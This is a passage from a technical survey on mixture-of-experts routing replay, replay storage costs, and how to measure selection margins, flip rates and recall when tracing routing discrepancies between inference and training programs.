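Replay is harder when the weights change partway through an answer. If the engine writes the first half with old weights, then reprocesses it with new ones before continuing, it may pick different experts for that half. The tokens in the first half depend on the old choices, but those in the second half depend on the new ones, so no single training pass can replay both correctly. Ma and colleagues suggest training on the two halves separately, which takes more computation, or making the engine replay its old choices when it reprocesses the text. The engine could also keep its old attention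 data, but the rest of the answer would then build on stale values.

Recorded choices can also go out of date during training. *PR2* (2026) identifies this as a key weakness of replay and tries to predict how the router will change over the next few updates.

### How much storage replay needs

The record for one token takes up

layers that select × k × bytes per index

The table allows four bytes for each position because two bytes can't number every position in a text of more than 65,536 tokens. An expert's number fits in two bytes.

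| Selector | Layers that select | k | Per token | Per 32,768-token text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B router | 48 | 8 | 768 bytes | 24 MiB |
| GLM-5.2 router | 75 | 8 | 1,200 bytes | 37.5 MiB |
| GLM-5 indexer | 80 | 2,048 | 640 KiB | 20 GiB |
| GLM-5.2 indexer | 21 | 2,048 | 168 KiB | 5.25 GiB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 indexer | 8 | 512 | 16 KiB | 512 MiB |

Ma and colleagues' largest possible batch has 2,048 answers of 32,768 tokens each. The router's record for that batch takes up 48 GiB, which they spread over the ordinary memory of many machines. A record for GLM-5's indexer would take up about 40 TiB for the same batch and would also have to travel between the engines, which supports the GLM-5 developers' decision not to replay it.

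Storing one bit for each earlier position, instead of a list of the selected positions, would reduce the record for a 32,768-token text from 8,192 bytes per token and layer to an average of 2,048. That would reduce GLM-5's 20 GiB to 5 GiB, which is still over 100 times the size of a router's record.

Newer models select positions in fewer layers. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2* explains that in GLM-5.2, one layer in each group of four selects positions and the next three reuse them. THUDM's recipe lists the selecting layers as 1, 2, 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 75, a total of 21 of the model's 78 layers. Reusing positions is meant to save computation, but it also makes a replay record almost four times smaller.

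### What later training runs found

Other developers have since adopted expert replay. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important mixture-of-experts-specific change for stable reinforcement learning. ZAYA1-8B picks only one expert per token, so a flip replaces that expert's entire contribution. Its developers used vLLM for generation, so the benefit isn't limited to SGLang.

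But a large model can train for a while without replay. *Miles v0.1* reports a 100-step run of GLM-5.2 on command-line tasks without replay but with truncated importance sampling. The divergence between the engines ended near its starting value, and the average reward rose from 0.44 to 0.56. The run generated answers while training continued, so some answers came from older weights. Miles's developers suggest that replay may have limited effect in such a setup. The run was also fairly short, since some of Ma and colleagues' runs collapsed after step 100.

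Indexer replay has had less success. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) describes an experimental version for DeepSeek-V4 that passed checks on short texts but had not been through a full training test. Short texts are an easy case because the model's indexer keeps 512 entries, each covering four tokens, so it rejects nothing until a text exceeds 2,048 tokens.

LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026) provides the most direct evidence against indexer replay. The training engine it describes reproduces the generation engine's fp4 rounding of the indexer's queries and keys. With these inputs matched, replaying the indexer's selections brought no measurable improvement in agreement, so the engineers let the training engine recompute them, though they still replay the choice of experts.

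Li's proof that fp4 dot products can be exact may explain this, since both engines would then compute the same dot products from matching inputs. GLM-5's developers might likewise have gained more from matching the indexer's inputs than from changing its top-k kernel.

The published DeepSeek-V4.1 run was stable over the 80 steps shown, with a KL divergence between the engines of 0.0012 to 0.0017. However, it limited answers to about 2,000 tokens, so in layers that combine tokens in pairs, the indexer chose 512 entries from only about 1,000 candidates in the answer, plus any in the prompt. A text of hundreds of thousands of tokens would put many more candidates near the selection boundary, so replay could still be useful for long texts.

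Later GLM software also controls the precision of the score calculation. NVIDIA's code for the GLM indexer computes its head weights in fp32 in every configuration. According to its documentation, this follows SGLang and the training engine for GLM-5.3.

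## How should selection margins be measured, reported and used to trace a flip?

A selection margin means little unless it is compared with the numerical error in the scores. If no score is off by more than e, a margin above 2e guarantees the same selected set, so a flip at a larger margin must have another cause. Engineers should measure margins on the scores that the selector ranks, and report them in units of the error, together with the flip rate. To trace a flip, they can first give their selector the reference program's scores, then give their scorer the reference's activations, and finally compare complete runs. Logging the margin for every decision takes little storage. One study of batch effects could not establish whether routing had caused them, because it logged no margins.

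### How large a margin is large enough

The selection margin, m, is the k-th highest score minus the (k+1)-th. Suppose two programs score the same candidates, and no score differs between them by more than e. In the first program, any selected candidate a leads any rejected candidate b by at least m. In the second, a's score is at most e lower and b's is at most e higher, so

a's new lead over b ≥ m − 2e

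If m is greater than 2e, every selected candidate stays ahead of every rejected one, so the selected set can't change. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proves this for routers.

With a smaller margin, the same argument limits which candidates can swap. A selected candidate can drop out only if its score is within 2e of the highest rejected score. A rejected one can get in only if its score is within 2e of the lowest selected score. (The guarantee for rescoring in the section on fp32 has the same basis.)

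Here is a router that keeps two of five experts. The last column gives the distance between each expert's fp32 score and the nearest fp32 score on the other side of the selection boundary.

| Expert | fp32 score | Score rounded to bf16 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.40 | 12.375 | +0.54 |
| 1 | 11.86 | 11.875 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 11.90 | 11.875 | +0.04 |
| 3 | 11.83 | 11.8125 | −0.07 |
| 4 | 11.10 | 11.125 | −0.80 |

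The fp32 router selects experts 0 and 2 with a margin of 0.04. Between 8 and 16, bf16 values are 0.0625 apart, so rounding moves a score by at most e = 0.03125. The margin is smaller than 2e = 0.0625, so the bf16 router may select a different set, but only experts 1 and 2 can swap. Here they tie in bf16, and the smaller-index rule selects expert 1.

If two fp32 routers add in different orders and their scores differ by at most 0.00001, about ten fp32 steps at this size, any margin above 0.00002 guarantees the same selection. The margin here is 2,000 times that threshold, so the two routers must agree.

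Real margins are often small enough for bf16 rounding to matter. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* found that 62 to 79% of router decisions in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B were within 0.1 of the boundary.

The condition also covers differences in the router's inputs. When the activation changes by a vector δ, an expert's score changes by at most the length of δ times the length of its weight vector, so the set can't change if

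length of δ < m / (2 × length of the longest weight vector)

With a margin of 0.04 and a longest weight vector of 1.5, the activation can move by just over 0.013 before the guarantee ends.

The 2e condition is cautious because it does not account for error that all candidates share. If the five scores rise by 0.10, 0.11, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.11 in another program, e is 0.12 and the condition requires a margin of 0.24. But one expert can gain on another by at most the largest change minus the smallest, which is 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02. When both programs' scores are available, this difference is a better threshold than 2e.

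### A margin for every candidate

The last column of the table is also useful for interpreting a model. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, define it as a routing margin for each expert:

m(i) = h(i) − τ(i)

Here h(i) is expert i's score, and τ(i) is the k-th highest score among the other experts, which expert i must exceed to be selected. The margin is positive for selected experts and negative for rejected ones. The smallest positive margin is the ordinary selection margin.

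They use it to explain in words why a router picks an expert. A sparse autoencoder first splits the activation into features, each with a strength z(f) and a direction d(f). The contribution of feature f to expert i's margin is then roughly

c(i, f) = z(f) × d(f) · ∇m(i)

where ∇m(i) is the gradient, the direction in which the activation would have to move to raise the margin fastest. If a feature contributes 0.10 to expert 2's margin of 0.04, removing the feature would lower the margin to about −0.06, and expert 2 would lose its place.

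For each expert, Lasy and colleagues choose the 45 features that contribute most specifically when the router selects it, and a language model writes a description from examples of those features. A second model uses the description to predict whether the expert is active on new text. On gpt-oss-20b, these predictions had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.49, compared with 0.30 for predictions based on which tokens an expert usually receives.

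The contribution is an approximation, as Lasy and colleagues acknowledge, partly because removing a feature can change which expert sets the threshold. In the table, expert 1 sets it for expert 2. If removing the feature also lowered expert 1's score by 0.05, expert 3 would set it instead. The analysis is also harder to reproduce because the autoencoders themselves select features by top-k or BatchTopK, so a feature close to its own selection boundary could appear in one program's explanation and not in another's.

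### Measuring the wrong gap

The most basic mistake is to log a different score from the one the router ranks. Suppose two experts score 0.60 and 0.58, and the router adds load-balancing offsets of 0 and 0.03. It ranks the totals, 0.60 and 0.61, so it selects the second expert by a margin of 0.01. A log of the raw scores would show the first expert ahead by 0.02, making the selection look like a bug.

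Some routers select in two stages and have a margin at each. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, describe a kernel for DeepSeek-V3's router, which divides the experts into eight groups. The router chooses groups by their two best scores, then chooses eight experts from the groups that remain. Here is a smaller version that keeps two of three groups, then two experts:

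| Group | Two best scores | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 and 0.20 | 1.10 | Rejected |
| B | 0.60 and 0.52 | 1.12 | Kept |
| C | 0.80 and 0.50 | 1.30 | Kept |

The router selects the experts that score 0.80 and 0.60. The next expert in the remaining groups scores 0.52, so the final margin is 0.08. Errors of up to 0.01 per score can't close that margin, but they can change which groups remain. The margin between groups B and A is 0.02, and each group's sum contains two scores, so it can be off by 0.02. Group B could fall to 1.10 while group A rises to 1.12. The expert scoring 0.60 would then lose its place to the one scoring 0.90. Someone who had logged only the final margin would see a flip despite a margin eight times the maximum score error, and would suspect a bug.

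Margins on logits (the raw scores) and margins on probabilities aren't comparable either. A sigmoid turns logits of 0 and 0.5 into 0.50 and 0.62, which are 0.12 apart, but it turns logits of 5 and 5.5 into 0.993 and 0.996, which are only 0.003 apart. Either scale works if the margin and the error are both on it, but when the router adds offsets, both must be on the scale where it adds them. With a softmax over all the experts, the logit margin is the natural log of the ratio of the two probabilities. For probabilities of 0.050 and 0.048, it is ln(0.050/0.048), or about 0.041.

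Low precision also distorts the distribution of margins, because a bf16 margin is either zero or at least one grid step. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips* estimated how often a model's two most likely next tokens nearly tie. With bf16 scores, this distortion made the estimate negative, which is impossible, in 50 of 54 cases, so the paper used fp32 output scores for all its margin analysis. For a selector that stores bf16 scores, it makes sense to count exact ties in the stored scores and compute margins from the fp32 sums before rounding.

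Finally, a report needs to state what the error is measured against. In the derivation above, e is the difference between two programs' scores. If e is instead each program's distance from the exact score, the two programs can differ by up to 2e, and the margin in either one has to exceed 4e to guarantee that they make the same selection.

### How many decisions are near a tie

The average margin is a poor guide to how often flips occur, because flips depend on the share of decisions with very small margins. In *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Rastegar (2026) develops a theory of this share for a related problem. A soft router uses every expert, weighted by a softmax of their scores divided by a temperature τ, while a hard router uses only the highest-scoring expert. As τ falls to zero, the soft router approaches the hard one everywhere except at ties.

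If the best of K experts leads by Δ, all the others together get a weight of at most

(K − 1) × exp(−Δ/τ)

Take two experts and a temperature of 0.1. With a lead of 0.5, the losing expert gets less than 1% of the weight, so the two routers nearly agree. With a lead of 0.05, it still gets 38%. The difference between the routers therefore comes almost entirely from inputs whose lead is not much larger than the temperature. Rastegar calls the probability of such inputs the boundary mass:

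BM(w) = probability that Δ ≤ w

The main result is that if BM(w) is at most C × w^α for some constants C and α, the two routers' average squared errors differ by at most a constant times τ^α, where τ is the temperature. For a smooth router choosing between two experts, α is typically 1, so halving the temperature halves the upper bound on the difference.

Although Rastegar doesn't study rounding and the theory covers only routers that pick one expert, boundary mass also matters for flips. By the stability condition, a flip requires a margin of at most 2e, so the flip rate can't exceed the share of decisions with margins that small. If margins are spread evenly near zero, halving e halves this limit.

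A limit is also available when only the average error is known. For any cutoff h, a decision with a margin of h or more can flip only if its error is at least h/2. If the average error is ē, that happens in at most 2ē/h of decisions, so

flip rate ≤ share of margins below h + 2ē/h

If 5% of margins are below 0.02 and the average error is 0.0001, at most 6% of decisions can flip. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips* proves an upper bound of this form for next-token choices, and measured flip rates were typically about 16% of that bound. Margins therefore give only a maximum flip rate, and counting flips is still the only way to get the actual rate.

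A fixed cutoff for near-ties can mislead. Xin counts a router decision as a near-tie if its margin is less than 1% of the spread of that token's scores. With total and active model size held constant, the results were:

| Experts | Near-ties early in training | Decisions flipped at step 16 | Decisions that differ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.7% | 0.44% | 68% |
| 16 | 6.6% | 0.23% | 94% |
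| 32 | 11.9% | 0.25% | 100% |
| 64 | 23.3% | 0.32% | 100% |

Near-ties became almost nine times as common, but early flips did not increase, probably because the 1% cutoff is much larger than the rounding error and most of these near-ties were never at risk of flipping. Each row comes from a single pair of runs, but the result is a good reason to measure margins in units of error instead.

Router design can also force margins to be small. Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026), in *MoRE*, study routers that first compress the activation to r numbers. They prove that if all the vectors have length at most 1, such a router can select at most (1 + 2/η)^r different sets with a margin of η or more. With r = 8 and η = 0.1, the limit is about 38 billion sets. There are 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 experts from 128, so the router could not select most of them with that margin. An ordinary router reads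 thousands of numbers, so this limit hardly constrains it.

### What to report

A report that compares two selectors should include these quantities, broken down by layer:

| Quantity | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Margin distribution | Divide each margin by the measured error, and give the median, the low percentiles and the share at or below 2 |
| Exact ties | Share of decisions in which the k-th and (k+1)-th stored scores are equal |
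| Flip rate | Share of decisions in which the selected sets differ |
| Recall | Average and lowest recall, with k and the number of candidates |
| Settings | Tie-breaking rule, treatment of zeros and NaN, number formats of the inputs, products, sum and stored score, kernel and library versions, GPU, batch size |

The same selections can have a high flip rate and high recall. If a router picks 8 experts and swaps one of them in every decision, its flip rate is 100% and its recall is 87.5%. An indexer that swaps one of its 2,048 positions in every decision also has a flip rate of 100%, but its recall is 99.95%.

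Recall also needs a baseline. Luo and colleagues had AI agents write an indexer kernel for a benchmark that requires every selected index to match the reference. This strict test led the agents to use fp32 sums and convert the fp8 inputs exactly. But in 69 of the 128 workloads, no text was longer than 2,048 tokens, so the kernel selected every token. In a representative workload from the rest, the four texts had 18, 11, 2,161 and 20 tokens. Only the third required a choice, and choosing at random would have given a recall of 95%. A report should leave out rows in which the selector keeps every candidate, and give k divided by n as the recall expected by chance.

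None of these quantities measures how much harm a flip does. *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It* compressed the stored attention data of OLMoE to 4 bits and ran the model with all four combinations of original or compressed calculations and original or compressed expert choices. About 31% of the added prediction error came through the expert choices.

The router margin was fairly good at detecting flips. A flipped decision had a smaller margin than an unflipped one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among flipped decisions, however, the margin separated harmful flips from harmless ones only 49% of the time, no better than guessing. In another of the paper's tests, restoring the original experts for tokens chosen by margin repaired 3.6% of the routing damage, while restoring them for the same number of randomly chosen tokens repaired 8.4%. Margins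 are therefore useful for judging reproducibility but not for deciding which flips to undo.

### What logging costs

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran one prompt in five batch contexts without a log, always taking the most likely next token. In the first test, the dense model Qwen3-8B produced two different answers and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B produced four. When Verma repeated the test five times, the counts fell to one for Qwen3-8B and two for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Another mixture-of-experts model, gpt-oss-20b, averaged 3.8 different answers.

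The dense Qwen3-14B also produced two answers, so a changing batch can alter the output without any router. Flipped experts are still an obvious possible cause of the differences in Qwen3-30B-A3B's answers, but Verma recorded no expert choices or margins and so doesn't claim that routing was the cause. In the first test, that model's answers began to differ at token 13. Logging expert choices and margins for the prompt and those few tokens would have shown whether any expert choice changed first, and by how small a margin.

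Such a log is small because an fp32 margin takes four bytes per layer, or 192 bytes per token for the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. For a 32,768-token text, the margins take 6 MiB, a quarter of the space needed for its expert choices. For DeepSeek-V4.1's indexer, the margins take 32 bytes per token, while a list of the selected positions takes 512 times as much. Margins are therefore practical to store for long texts even where the selections aren't.

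If that is still too much data, a program can keep a histogram of margins for each layer. With 64 eight-byte bins per layer, 48 layers need 24 KiB, however long the run is. The histograms don't record which token each margin came from, so they can describe a model but can't help trace a flip.

Computing the margin adds little work in principle. A router that picks eight experts only has to find the ninth-highest score as well. In radix select, the final pass reads every score anyway, so it can also track the highest one below the threshold. If more candidates tie at the threshold than there are places left, the margin is zero, and the kernel can detect this from counts it already has. Xin says that logging near-ties and changed decisions adds little overhead, but gives no timings. Counting changed decisions also requires a second run for comparison, which usually takes far more computation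 than the logging.

Asking a library for k + 1 candidates instead of k can switch the program to another kernel that treats ties differently. PyTorch's newer radix kernel, for example, supports a k of 512 but not 513. It is safer to leave the original selection call unchanged and calculate the margin in a separate call.

### Tracing a flip in three steps

Suppose someone rewrites an open-weight model's code to expose its routing, and wants the expert choices to match the original program's. They first run the original on a fixed text and save each router's input activation, the scores it ranks and the experts it selects. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this takes about 0.2 GB per thousand tokens. Both programs have to process the same text, because if each generated its own, one changed token would alter everything after it.

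1. Give the new selector the original scores. The selected sets should match exactly, since the selector does no arithmetic that could round differently. A mismatch means that the new program breaks ties differently, treats zeros or NaN differently, converts the scores to a lower precision, drops candidates or mixes up indices.
2. Give the new scorer the original activations, one layer at a time. Errors can't build up, because every layer starts from the correct input. New mismatches come from the scoring, for example from a different reduction order, a missing offset or weights in the wrong layout.
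3. Run the whole new model on the text. Any further mismatches come from the activations that reach the selectors.

Suppose 100% of the sets match in the first step, 99.9% in the second and 93% in the third. Almost all the flips then come from parts of the model other than the router, and a more precise router would barely reduce them.

The complete run has to come last because flips can cause more flips. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) describes how an early error in the activations can change a later expert choice, adding more error. The margin guarantee doesn't cover this process because, as *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) points out, a theorem that assumes a positive margin throughout applies only while the selected set stays fixed. In a complete run, therefore, only the earliest flips are good evidence of the cause. Forcing the new program to replay the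 original expert choices shows how much of the difference would remain without flips.

Huang (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a*, describes a search of this kind in a version of the model for AMD's MI250 accelerators. A faster way of computing the indexer's queries matched saved data from one layer but failed a test on the running model. In layer 2, three selected entries changed across two queries. The top-k step had selected correctly from the scores it received, so Huang traced the discrepancy to the matrix multiplication that produced the queries and left the new method switched off.

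The three changed entries caused 291 differences when Huang compared sorted lists instead of sets, because one new entry shifts every entry after it. Huang doesn't report the margins of the three entries, so it isn't clear whether the new method had a bug or rounded differently.

### Telling rounding from a bug

To tell rounding from a bug, an engineer needs to know how much error rounding normally causes. The engineer has to measure this with a control, such as running the original program with a different batch size and seeing how far its scores move. Using the difference between the two programs under comparison would let even a serious bug pass the test, because if their scores differ by at most e, no flip can occur at a margin above 2e.

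With an e from a control, flips at margins up to 2e are consistent with rounding, and flips at much larger margins suggest a bug. Xin's training runs show how the two patterns differ. Some runs changed only the order of additions or the last bit of one weight. Others changed a rule, by applying the expert capacity limit or the load-balancing calculation to each machine separately. Those changes were deliberate, but they resemble a bug in that the program calculates something different. At step 16, the flip rates were:

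| Change | All decisions | The 10% with the smallest margins | The other 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work split between two processes | 0.08% | 0.66% | 0.010% |
| Last bit of one weight | 0.06% | 0.56% | 0.008% |
| Capacity limit per machine | 3.36% | 26.70% | 0.764% |
| Load balancing per machine | 2.52% | 21.35% | 0.427% |

Like the rounding changes, the rule changes flipped mostly small-margin decisions. Clustering near the boundary therefore doesn't prove that rounding is the cause, because any small disturbance reverses the closest decisions first. The number of flips, shown in the last column, is a clearer sign. The rule changes flipped at least 40 times as many decisions as the rounding changes, and the median margin of those decisions was about 20 times as large.

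This test works only near the start of the divergence. From step 128 on, margins hardly distinguished flipped decisions from the rest in any of Xin's runs, because the weights had drifted apart. In a comparison of two programs with fixed weights, the first layer with flips is the equivalent of the start of the divergence.

The pattern of flips often narrows down the cause further:

| Pattern | Likely cause |
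|---|---|
| Only at exact ties | Tie-breaking rule |
| Only at margins up to 2e | Precision or reduction order |
| At large margins in every layer | Missing offset, wrong constant or wrong weight layout |
| At large margins in certain index ranges | Chunk numbering or a full buffer |
| At large margins only in some batch sizes | A different kernel for those sizes |

Comparing the right intermediate result usually makes a serious bug obvious. In an early version of Huang's program, the first half of each expert's calculation had a cosine similarity of 0.999996 with the correct result (1 means the same direction), but the second half had only 0.24 because the program was reading blocks of weights in the wrong order. That version had appeared to run at about 60 tokens per second, a result Huang withdrew.

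Other bugs pass because the test is too easy. Huang also found that the program read the scaling factors of compressed weights in the wrong order. The artificial test data could not reveal this because it used a single constant scale. In another case, several GPUs used attention values that belonged to the first GPU. The old kernel had the same bug, so matching its output did not show that the new kernel was correct, and the corrected kernel would have failed the comparison.
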